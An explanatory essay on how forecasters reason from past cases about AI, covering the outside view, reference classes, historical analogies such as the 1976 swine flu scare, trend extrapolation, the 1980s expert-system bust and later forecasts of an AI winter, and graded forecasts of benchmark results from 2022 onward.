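# Mistaking the new for the familiar in AI forecasting and threat assessment

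## Forecasting from the past: reference classes, analogies and trends

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, when, and with what consequences. Threat assessment, a closely related practice, means estimating how much harm a system could do, or help somebody do, and how likely that harm is. Companies use these estimates when deciding which models to release, and governments use them when deciding what to regulate. Because there is no data from the future, nearly everyone who makes these estimates starts from something that has already happened.

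An economist compares a fast-growing AI company to an internet firm of 1999. A security analyst reads that an AI agent broke into a server and files the event with thousands of other break-ins. Such comparisons are often right, since most new things turn out much like old ones, but forecasters can err in two directions. They make a *missed break* when they treat something new as a repeat of a known pattern, and a *false alarm* when they announce a break where the known pattern continued.

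### The outside view

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed the best-known method for forecasting from past cases, drawing partly on an embarrassingly poor forecast by Kahneman's own team. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalled that in the 1970s he led a team writing a school textbook on decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year, he asked each member to write down how long a finished draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. Fox already knew this when he wrote down his own estimate of about two years. The team carried on and completed the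 book eight years later.

The team had first taken the *inside view*, forecasting from the details of its own case, such as the chapters it had written and its pace so far. Fox's second answer took the *outside view*, forecasting from the record of similar cases. The other curriculum teams formed the *reference class*, the set of past cases a forecaster groups a new case with to estimate how it will turn out. The 40 percent was a *base rate*, how often an outcome occurred within the class.

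The inside view tends towards optimism partly because people who think through a plan step by step rarely notice how small risks add up. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) gave the example of a building that will open on time only if there is no strike, late delivery or freak weather. Each of these is unlikely, but it may be quite likely that at least one will happen. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, a 1993 paper, Kahneman and Dan Lovallo added that decision makers strongly tend to treat each problem as unique, and so neglect the statistics of the past.

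Taking the outside view does not mean throwing the details away. Kahneman and Tversky proposed starting from the average of the class and moving from there towards one's own impression of the case, by an amount that depends on how good such impressions have proved:

forecast = class average + *r* × (impression − class average)

Here *r* is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes. Their example is a publisher who expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies when books of its kind average 4,000. The publisher can pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80 percent of the time, which gives a rough *r* of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. A publisher with no skill should forecast 4,000 for every book of this kind.

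The procedure needs a class with a known record, and Kahneman and Tversky conceded that some questions have hardly any, such as the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 or the date of a cure for leukemia. Many questions about AI look like these. Their partial remedy was to forecast a different quantity. It is hard to say what a novel product usually costs to develop, but one can compare the percentages by which development projects of all kinds overrun their budgets. Similarly, although there is no record of machines taking over all of a scientist's work, forecasters can check how past promises of AI milestones by certain dates turned out.

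### One case, many classes

A harder problem arises when there are too many reference classes. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek explained that the same event can be classified in different ways, and that its probability can change with the classification. Philosophers usually treat this *reference class problem* as a defect of theories that define probability as frequency, but Hájek argued that the other main theories have versions of it too.

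The publisher's novel could be compared with other books by the same author, books on the same topic, or hardcover novels in general. Kahneman and Tversky saw a trade-off between how much data a class provides and how closely its members resemble the book. Hardcover novels provide the most data but may have little in common with the book, while the author's other books resemble it most but there may be only four of them.

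A foreign-policy example shows how far apart the answers can be. The *Applied History Manifesto*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, reports a study of 16 cases from the last 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve ended in war, a base rate of 75 percent. The manifesto also reports a comparison of the United States and China today with the European powers of 1914, which concluded that war in the coming decade was more likely than its author had thought, "but still unlikely". The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because the study of 16 cases had no ten-year limit. But a reader who saw only the first would come away with a much greater sense of danger than one who saw only the second.

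In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025), Roth and Tolbert argue that purely statistical tools can keep the reference class problem small when a system makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. The large questions about AI are mostly individual cases, so someone has to choose the reference class and defend the choice.

People often don't defend their choice of reference class. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo complained that "outside view" had come to cover many kinds of reasoning besides counting how often similar events occurred in similar situations. He recommended replacing the term with more precise words. That seems excessive, but his complaint is sound, because "the outside view suggests otherwise" is empty until the speaker names the reference class.

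### Analogies

Many comparisons with the past are *historical analogies*, inferences that because a new thing resembles a past one in some respects, it will resemble it in others. An analogy works like a reference class with one member, which is too few to give a base rate. Carroll and Sørensen (2024) note that business strategists rely heavily on analogies, although many logicians consider them a weak form of argument. The political scientist Alexander George called it dangerous to try to draw lessons from a single case.

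The American swine flu scare of 1976 shows the danger in a field outside computing. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) reconstructed it in *The Swine Flu Affair*, at the request of the US health secretary. That January, recruits at Fort Dix, an Army camp in New Jersey, came down with influenza. One of them refused a hospital bed, went on an overnight hike and died. In February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found swine flu in him and three others. Experts believed that a swine flu virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed some 20 million people. The CDC mentioned 1918 at its press conference, and one television network showed old photographs of people in masks. The government then set out to vaccinate every American. Neustadt and Fineberg report that more than 40 million people got the vaccine and that the disease never reappeared.

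This was a false alarm, and an analogy helped to produce it. Comparisons with the past can cause undue alarm as well as the complacency they are known for, depending on which past events people pick.

Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, went on to write *Thinking in Time* (1986) with the historian Ernest May, a book of methods for using history in government. The simplest takes a sheet of paper. Write the analogy at the top, draw a line down the middle, and list what is similar on one side and what is different on the other. As the Belfer Center retells May's advice, anyone who cannot find three entries for each column should consult a historian. For the Fort Dix virus, in March 1976, the sheet might have looked like this:

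| Similar to 1918 | Different from 1918 |
|---|---|
| A virus of the swine type | Antibiotics could treat the bacterial pneumonia that had killed many victims |
| Spread from person to person | No known human spread outside one camp |
| Struck young soldiers, a group that died in large numbers in 1918 | One death among as many as 500 infections |

The analogy passes May's test with three entries in each column, so the count is little help in judging it. Reading the entries is more useful. Most of the left column concerns what kind of virus this was and whom it could infect, while the right column concerns how far it had spread and how many people it would kill, which is what the officials needed to know.

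*A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes several other methods from the book, which deal with the assumptions around an analogy. They include sorting beliefs into known, unclear and presumed; putting odds on the expected outcome; and asking what new evidence would change a current presumption, which Neustadt and May called "Alexander's question". Their model of good practice was the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's advisers compared a surprise air strike on Cuba with the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, and the comparison helped turn Kennedy against the strike. They also raised the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade but found them less instructive and dropped them. Neustadt and May wrote their methods down a quarter of a century later, so the crisis illustrates the methods but did not test them.

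### Trends

*Trend extrapolation* is a forecast that continues a measured curve at its past rate. A forecast from 1976 is a poor example because it relied on only two intervals. In the week the CDC identified the swine flu virus, the influenza specialist Edwin Kilbourne pointed out in the *New York Times* that pandemics had come in 1946, 1957 and 1968, exactly eleven years apart. He concluded that "11 plus 1968 is 1979", though he called this perhaps simplistic. Two other researchers had proposed a different cycle for influenza in 1973. They argued that old forms of the virus return once enough people lack immunity, and they expected a swine-type virus between about 1985 and 1991, at least six years after Kilbourne's date.

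AI forecasters usually have better material, including years of scores from *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks used to compare AI systems. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Ege Erdil (2025) argues that whether extrapolating from such scores is enough depends on the task. If AI systems already have some minimal competence at it, extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict the rate of progress. But when they can do little or none of the task, the curve is flat, and extending it may put success decades or centuries away. For those tasks, Erdil prefers to reason from first principles about how much computation, data and feedback a machine would need.

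His evidence is a series of forecasts that assumed future AI would be more of the same. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne expected computers to do well where a programmer could write out the procedure in advance. Systems that learned their own procedures from data soon made that view outdated. Economists then described AI as a technology of cheap prediction, which fit the systems of the mid-2010s but not later ones that write and draw. A 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, meant to show what AI could and could not do, lists neither programming nor mathematics.

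Erdil makes the same objection to a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add about 0.7 percent to economic output in ten years. Acemoglu took about 20 percent of work tasks as exposed to language models and assumed that automation would be profitable for 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. A cost saving of about 15 percent on each of these tasks gives the total of about 0.7 percent. Erdil finds this reasonable for a technology that amounts to better language models, but he objects to the assumption that the list of exposed tasks will stay the same for a decade.

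Erdil's own alternative starts from the human brain, which shows that human-level intelligence is possible. By common estimates a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or roughly 10²⁴ in the billion seconds it takes a person to reach the age of 30. The largest AI training runs had passed that figure by about 2023, but the field still lacked a learning method as good as the brain's. Evolution found one with a search that took at most 10⁴⁵ operations. Erdil estimated that the AI field had used 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations to date and expected this total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. That growth would cover three of the 15 to 19 powers of ten between the field's total and evolution's upper limit. If the field is equally likely to find the method at any of them, the chance of finding it by 2030 is up to 20 percent. Erdil halved this to allow for errors in the model, then added that the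 true figure should be significantly higher than 10 percent, because developers can make up for a worse method with more computation.

The weak point is the assumption of "equally likely", which expresses ignorance but largely determines the conclusion. Erdil's history is also one-sided, since he lists failed extrapolations but does not look for failed first-principles forecasts. His most famous example of first-principles reasoning, Ray Kurzweil's 1999 forecast of human-level AI in 2029, itself relies partly on a trend, because it combines an estimate of the brain's power with the long-run growth in computing speed.

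The more modest half of his claim has some support. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared survey forecasts with results on several benchmarks. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the starting score was 24.5 percent, the median forecast was 60 percent, and the result was 72.6 percent. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent. Forecasts were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of computer hacking. Overall, the forecasters came closer than participants in a 2022 tournament had on similar questions.

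### Weighing a record against a curve

A forecaster will often have both a discouraging record and an encouraging curve. Suppose a company announces that its next model will pass some hard test within the year. All the numbers that follow are invented. Class A holds past promises about AI, of which 10 percent came true on time. Class B holds earlier forecasts read off the measured trend, of which 80 percent came true. A forecaster with no reason to prefer either class gives each half the weight:

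0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 80% = 45%

The weight on a class is the forecaster's confidence that the new case belongs there. Now the model passes. A pass was eight times as likely if B is the right class as if A is, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, moves the weight on B to

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.40 ÷ 0.45 = 89%

The forecast for the next test of the same kind is then 0.89 × 80% + 0.11 × 10%, or 72 percent. A second pass would raise it to 79 percent. If the model had failed the first test, the weight on B would have dropped to 18 percent and the next forecast to 23 percent.

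A second forecaster starts from the same 45 percent but never revises the weights. After five passes in a row this forecaster still gives 45 percent, although such a run would have only about a 2 percent chance if 45 percent were correct each time. If B is the right class, the forecaster will keep giving 45 percent to things that happen 80 percent of the time, and so will miss the break despite having had the right class on the list from the start. In practice, people rarely say that they are holding their weights fixed, and instead find a new reason to discount each success.

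Sometimes the reason is good. If one new model passes five tests, that is closer to one success than to five. The calculation also assumes that one of the two classes fits and will continue to fit. A trend can have a *structural break*, a point at which its rate or level changes, and statisticians have tests for finding one.

Quick revision can also mislead. If A is the right class, the first test will still succeed one time in ten, and the forecaster who began with equal weights will then put the chance of another success at 72 percent when it is really 10. A sceptic who began with only 1 percent on the trend would go no higher than 15 percent after the same success, and so would avoid the false alarm. But if the trend is the better guide, the sceptic's forecasts rise slowly, to 15 percent after one success, 37 after two and 69 after three. If the tests come once a year, the sceptic will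 underestimate the chance of success for several years.

No choice of starting weights removes both errors. Kahneman and Tversky made the same point about their correction, which pulls forecasts towards the average and so almost never predicts an exceptional outcome. They argued that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptions only by wrongly labeling many ordinary cases as exceptional, and in most situations they thought this was not worthwhile. An analyst of threats may judge otherwise, because the two errors can differ in how much harm they do. In 1976 the possible errors were producing a vaccine for a pandemic that never came and facing a pandemic without a vaccine, which are not equally harmful. Only better evidence reduces both errors together. If promises of the old kind had passed the test 1 percent of the time instead of 10, a pass would have been much stronger evidence that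 a promise was not of the old kind.

### Judging an old forecast

Forecasters should be judged by what somebody could have known at the time, not by the outcome. Kahneman and Tversky warned of the hindsight fallacy, in which people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was. When officials met at the CDC on 14 February 1976, all agreed that they could not tell a coming pandemic from a fluke. Blood tests suggested that the virus had spread widely among soldiers. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, give more than 200 infections. David Sencer had directed the CDC in 1976, so the account is partly a defense of his own actions, but Neustadt and Fineberg, who had no such stake, give a figure as high as 500. Alarm in February was therefore reasonable. By March the officials also knew that searches in New Jersey, at other Army camps and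 abroad had found no further spread, and a critic can fairly ask how much weight they gave to that.

Judging a forecast also requires knowing the probability it gave. An official who had put the chance of a pandemic at one in ten would not have been proved wrong when none came, since the forecast made that the more likely result. If an event happens, a forecast that gave it a 2 percent chance is stronger evidence of poor judgment than one that gave it 40 percent. Only a series of forecasts can show whether events happen as often as a person's probabilities imply, and people generally do poorly on this test. Kahneman and Tversky reported that when people give a range they are 98 percent sure contains the answer, the answer typically falls outside it more than a quarter of the time. One accurate forecast also proves little, because it may be luck. Kahneman called the accuracy of Fox's estimate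 of seven to ten years "surely a fluke" and based the case for the outside view on general grounds.

Another test of a comparison is whether the forecast would change without it. Kilbourne had no reason to name 1979 without the eleven-year cycle. Neustadt and Fineberg thought that without 1918, the facts from Fort Dix were "scarcely news at all". Other comparisons make no difference to the forecast. Donato recalls Andrew Lang's joke that politicians use statistics as a drunkard uses a lamppost, for support rather than illumination, and says they use history the same way. For example, a critic might use a model's mistakes to argue in detail that it will never write reliable software, then add that people said the same of the expert systems of the 1980s. If the model then learns to write reliable software, the fault lies in the argument about its mistakes, and the episode is poor evidence about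 forecasting from history.

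## Expert systems and the forecasts of another AI winter

An expert system was a program that imitated a specialist's decisions by following if-then rules that people had written. A separate program, the *inference engine*, worked out which rules applied to each case.

The best-known commercial example was XCON, originally called R1, which configured orders for minicomputers at the Digital Equipment Corporation. One of its rules, in plain English, might have been to add a cable if the order included a disk drive but no cable for it. The engine searched for a rule whose condition matched the order, carried out the instruction, and searched again, since the new cable might meet the condition of another rule. It stopped when no rule matched. Programmers call this forward chaining. MYCIN, a medical diagnosis system, used backward chaining. It started from a possible diagnosis, looked up the rules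 that would establish it, and checked whether their conditions held.

### Boom and bust in the 1980s

Companies hoped expert systems would save money and let a whole organization draw on the knowledge of a few specialists. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Luke Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes textbook figures that explain the enthusiasm. By 1986 XCON was saving Digital an estimated $40 million a year. By 1988 the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development, and was saving about $10 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

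The same figures suggest that companies buying expert systems because of XCON were reasoning from an exceptional case. DuPont saved about $100,000 for each system in use, one four-hundredth of what XCON saved.

In 1981 Japan's government announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. American companies responded by forming a research consortium, and Britain restored the funding it had cut in the 1970s. After ten years, Japan had not built the promised machines.

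The expert-system market failed mainly because knowledge was expensive to acquire and maintain. As Senator (2026) recounts in *Implications for AI Research*, engineers had to draw the rules out of specialists and write them down, which people in the field came to see as the main obstacle. Several firms sold "shells", which were inference engines without any rules, but few customers wanted one because adding the rules was the costly part. The systems could not learn, so when a product or procedure changed, somebody had to find and rewrite the affected rules. They were also *brittle*, meaning that their answers became unreliable at the edge of what the rules covered.

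Even an expert system that worked could be worth little. Diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job, so a program that diagnosed well did not save doctors much time. An airline reservation may pass through many hands over several days, and to handle that the airline mostly needs a good database.

The hardware market collapsed too. Companies such as Symbolics had built workstations specially for Lisp, the language of most AI research. General-purpose workstations from Sun and Apollo had many more customers, soon overtook the Lisp machines, and cost far less.

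An *AI winter* followed, a period in which funding and interest fell sharply after AI failed to meet expectations. Senator dates it from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. The technique survived as a component of other products, including Oracle's databases. Some researchers had correctly forecast the winter. The phrase comes from a 1984 panel, near the peak of the boom, where the AI researcher Drew McDermott described a worry among older colleagues that "expectations about AI are too high".

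### Forecasts of another winter

Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, took off in 2012, and people who remembered the 1980s soon compared the two booms. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017), who had worked in AI since the 1970s, published an essay on seven mistakes behind predictions about AI. He wrote that people had overestimated AI "in the 1960's, in the 1980's, and I believe again now".

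One of the seven mistakes was to assume that exponential growth will continue. The storage in a $400 iPod doubled every year from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. At that rate it would have reached about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, when the best iPhone had 256. Brooks called the success of deep learning "an isolated event", thirty years in the making, and saw no law that determined when the next one would come. He disputed the predicted timing of progress but did not forecast a winter, and he expected people to underestimate AI in the long run.

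Filip Piekniewski, a computer-vision researcher, forecast an AI winter in a post on 28 May 2018, later republished by VentureBeat as *The AI winter is well on its way* (2018). "I'm pretty positive it is coming, perhaps sooner rather than later," he wrote. His main argument was that deep learning did not scale. Image-recognition networks had stopped improving much once they used about a hundred times the computing power of AlexNet, the network that started the boom. He argued that more computing power would help little without at least ten times more data, which in practice only simulated games could supply. He also pointed to self-driving cars, one of which had just killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Less convincingly, he cited a fall in Andrew Ng's tweets, from 0.8 a day in 2016 to 0.26.

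That October, Piekniewski (2018) made the comparison with the 1980s explicit in *AI winter*. Tesla's head of AI, Andrej Karpathy, had been promoting "software 2.0", the idea that people would train computers instead of programming them. The idea reminded him of the expert-system mania and of the Fifth Generation machines, which were meant to program themselves from a logical specification. "I'm pretty certain this software 2.0 nonsense will share the same fate," Piekniewski wrote. The post also said that AI had yet to solve the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, but three days later he added a note that OpenAI had solved it.

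The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a more careful argument in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus on 10 March 2022. The title is stronger than the text, where he wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits". In 2020 researchers at OpenAI had found that language models improved in a regular way as they got larger and were trained on more data. Marcus objected that the researchers had measured how well the models predicted words, not how well they understood them. He added that the regularity was only an observation and might not last. He thought progress would very likely require combining neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI.

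OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many people found it disappointing. Two days later Marcus (2025), in *GPT-5*, called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". On 18 August Advisor Perspectives' *Is AI Winter Upon Us* (2025), a column that first ran in Bloomberg Opinion, returned to a forecast from the start of the year that investors should expect a winter in "tangible progress", though not necessarily in investment. This changes the meaning of the term, since the winter of the 1980s was a fall in funding. By October Goldman (2025), in *We're not in an 'AI winter'*, preferred the term "cold snap".

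In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport gave a reason AI progress might slow. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had improved through *pretraining*, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Newport reported that after GPT-4, companies got diminishing returns from more pretraining and turned to *post-training*, which refines a pretrained model for particular kinds of task. He compared this to souping up a car instead of building a better one, and expected further gains to be incremental.

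### The record to late 2026

By December 2026 no winter had come in either sense. Senator reports that corporate investment in AI passed $252 billion in 2024, and that the number of papers with large language models in their titles at AAAI, a leading AI conference, rose from one in 2022 to 264 in 2025. Progress also continued. GPT-5 scored 9.9 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*. Fifteen months later OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent, according to the test's organizers, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

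In his 2017 essay, Brooks wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. Nine years later, in an October 2026 securities filing reported by Infobae, Anthropic said its model Claude accounted for over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September.

The disappointment of August 2025 had some basis. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5*, conceded that OpenAI had botched the release and that the improvement was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But he judged at least two of the three main new models to be the best of their kind. Many people seem to have revised their views based on the launch and neglected the models. Wiblin (2026) recalls that in the second half of 2025, forecasts of when AI would transform the world shifted to much later dates. Yet Raschka (2025), in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, reviewed the same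 year and found "no sign of progress saturating or slowing down".

Newport's diagnosis holds up better than his forecast. Raschka agrees that at the start of 2025 further scaling was doing little to change how models felt in use. But Newport underrated post-training, especially training that rewards a model for reasoning its way to answers that a program can check. People have long disagreed about whether a field must slow down when one of its methods does. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes the futurist Ray Kurzweil's view that each technology levels off in turn while its successors keep overall progress going. Brooks would answer that successors don't arrive on a schedule. In this case, however, the successor already existed when Newport wrote. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, and Newport's article discusses it.

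These forecasts relied on the 1980s to different degrees. Marcus's 2022 essay mentions expert systems once, in a list of past fads, and would read much the same without them. The 2025 column took little more than the word "winter" from that period. Only Brooks and Piekniewski treated the 1980s as evidence, and Piekniewski also had a technical argument that did not depend on that history. These forecasts are therefore weaker evidence of the dangers of historical analogy than their vocabulary suggests.

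### Testing the analogy

Commercial excitement is the easiest similarity between expert systems and language models to confirm, but the least useful for forecasting. Senator puts investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985, far below today's investment even after adjusting for inflation. But excitement also came before the success of the internet. Senator thinks a boom can end in disillusionment, as it did for expert systems, in slow deflation to a realistic level, or in what he calls explosion, when a technology meets or exceeds expectations. He thinks slow deflation is most likely for language models but does not rule out explosion. Since excitement comes before all three outcomes, it gives a forecaster almost no reason to expect one over the others.

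Neural networks resemble expert systems more closely in their brittleness. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. The model continued, "drink it. You are now dead." An expert system could be just as wrong, though less fluent, about a case its rules didn't cover. But engineers fixed expert systems rule by rule, and each new rule covered only the cases its author had thought of. Retraining a neural network on more data can remove many errors at once, including some that developers haven't listed, but nobody can read the network's billions of numbers to see exactly what changed.

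Expert systems and language models are even less alike in how their maintenance is paid for. XCON needed new rules whenever Digital launched a new component, and Digital alone paid for them. Language models also go out of date, and training a new one is very expensive, but a developer can spread the cost over millions of customers.

A different problem, fitting AI into an organization's work, has carried over from the 1980s. Senator cites an MIT project which found that 95 percent of companies' pilot projects with generative AI were failing. A program can do its task well without making the whole job much quicker, as happened with the doctors and airlines of the 1980s.

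Deep learning also differs from expert systems in three ways, the most obvious being that it learns from data. Critics noticed at the time that expert systems did not. A 1984 *Fortune* article, which Muehlhauser quotes, said that expert systems showed fewer signs of intelligence, such as the ability to learn, than the code-breaking programs of the Second World War. Piekniewski's comparison fails on this point, because deep learning removes the step that made expert systems so expensive. A Fifth Generation computer would still have needed a person to write the specification, whereas "software 2.0" needs examples. Piekniewski was right that examples were the constraint, but he looked for them in simulated games, while the developers of language models found them in text on the internet.

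A single system can also now do a wider range of tasks. The makers of expert system shells could sell an engine that worked for any subject but contained no knowledge, or build an expensive system for one subject. A language model comes with knowledge of many subjects. In 2017, Brooks illustrated how narrow AI was with a system that could correctly label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park" but had no chance of answering whether a person can eat a Frisbee. He was right about the systems he described, but models that handle both images and text can now answer such questions.

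Computing power also affects neural networks differently from expert systems. A faster computer ran XCON's rules faster but did not add any. In the 1984 *Fortune* article, the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank argued that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. With neural networks, more computing power can produce a more capable system, provided there is enough data to train on. Falling computer prices, which ruined the makers of Lisp machines by making general-purpose machines cheap, have helped the developers of language models.

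How much each forecaster can be faulted depends on when these differences became visible. General-purpose models did not exist in 2017, and Brooks accurately described the systems of the day. Piekniewski could see in 2018 that neural networks learned from examples, but he gave this too little weight when he compared them with the Fifth Generation. By 2022 the scaling results were public, and Marcus at least addressed them. The commentators of August 2025 have the weakest excuse, because they could have weighed one disappointing launch against several years of large gains.

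### Has AI always been overpromised?

Many of these forecasts are based on the belief that AI researchers always promise too much. To find out whether to discount current predictions for this reason, Muehlhauser read several histories of the field and traced many old predictions to their original sources.

Early forecasts about AI have a poor record. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion in science in 1978. By 1970 he was making a similar forecast for about 1994.

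However, some of the most quoted examples are doubtful. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". A 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists in or near the field found much more caution than the famous quotations suggest. Only 27 percent expected human-level machines within 20 years, and 42 percent thought they would take more than 50.

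Muehlhauser concludes that the boom of the 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial products, not human-level AI. A search for published forecasts of human-level AI by individuals found only three from 1971 to 1992. These were extrapolations from the growth of computing power, with no apparent connection to expert systems. The collapse of the expert-system market is therefore good evidence about how companies oversell business software, but much weaker evidence about forecasts of human-level AI, because hardly anyone was making them.

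Muehlhauser also looked at who had made the 65 forecasts in the collection. The earliest AI scientists made 5, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s made 18, and 23 came from people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Together these groups made 46 of the 65, or about 70 percent. Members of one circle may share assumptions, so their forecasts do not count as independent trials. The forecasts from Kruel's interviews were also only four or five years old when Muehlhauser wrote, so they had had little time to fail.

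The claim that AI has always been overpromised thus combines several records that bear on different questions. For promises of human-level AI, it rests mostly on the period from 1956 to 1973, which was one large failure rather than a series. The winters are also fewer and less distinct than the phrase "another AI winter" implies. Senator counts two, and the first supposedly covered half of the decade from about 1975 that the AI researcher Nils Nilsson called "boomtimes". These points do not make today's promises credible, but they mean that the history gives a forecaster only a weak reason to discount them, and that evidence about current systems should count for more.

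### What the sceptics got right

Marcus can reply that he never forecast a winter. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he described the 2022 essay as "about why scaling wouldn't get us to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He can add that companies came to rely on more than pretraining, and that today's models often write and run programs to check their work, which makes them hybrids of a kind. This defense is reasonable but only partly convincing. The newer training methods still improve neural networks by using more computing power, and the networks write those programs themselves, so the rules Marcus wanted back have returned mostly as tools for the networks to use.

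His complaint about reliability is still relevant. He wrote in 2022 that larger models were becoming more fluent without becoming more trustworthy, and in 2026 Senator still listed hallucination, in which models confidently state falsehoods, among the field's unresolved problems.

The sceptics did best on self-driving cars. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* (2018) listed the industry's promises: full autonomy from Tesla in 2018, and self-driving cars from General Motors in 2019 and Ford in 2021. All three companies missed their dates. Brooks predicted in January 2018 that driverless taxis would not reach ten major American cities before 2025. Waymo, the leading service, was in five that year, as he reports in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026).

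Rare situations remained a problem even for Waymo. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco on 20 December 2025, its cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sometimes asked a human to confirm what to do, and the requests piled up faster than staff could answer them. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes intersections full of stationary Waymos. Piekniewski had expected this sort of trouble, but he was wrong to treat cars as the leading indicator for all of AI. A car that fails once in a thousand unusual situations may kill someone, while a person who gets a bad paragraph from a language model can often ask for another.

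Brooks's record on robots is also good. He said in 2018 that no robot would carry parcels from a van into a house before 2028, and by mid-2026 he had seen no plausible demonstration. He grades his predictions about AI itself more generously. He had predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models as a success. But the language models that arrived in 2023 were a much larger version of deep learning itself.

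Marcus also scores his own predictions, and in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* he counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. He then predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027 and that humanoid home robots would remain mostly demonstrations. Predictions that something will not happen within a year or two are usually safe, so a high score on them shows less skill than it appears to.

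Critics have confused a technique with a whole field before. Muehlhauser expected the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 attack on AI to be poor, but it impressed him. He judged that Dreyfus had been largely right about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. However, Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer using the programming methods of his day.

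## Forecasts of test scores and mathematics, 2022 to 2026

Most people who forecast an AI winter gave neither a date nor a probability, so people can still argue about how wrong they were. A forecast that models will score 40 percent on a particular test by a particular day is much easier to grade. Since 2022 several groups have collected forecasts of this kind, some from hundreds of people, and many of the outcomes are now known.

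### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and ended just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Of its 169 participants, 80 were *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, mostly on short-run geopolitical questions. The other 89 were experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The organizers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that helped other participants forecast better. Many of the 172 questions were about events decades away, including human extinction, but 38 had answers by 2025.

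Four of the 38 concerned AI's results on tests. MATH is a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text. The fourth question asked when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. That happened in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on what actually happened:

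| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Most of these rows prove little by themselves. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of getting them all would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. If they were as closely linked as possible, the chance would equal the smallest figure in each column, which is 2.3 percent for the superforecasters and 8.6 percent for the experts. The outcomes were clearly linked, since a better language model raises all four scores, so the right numbers lie somewhere in between. The superforecasters therefore made one mistake about language models rather than four separate ones, but it was a large one even on the calculation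 most favorable to them.

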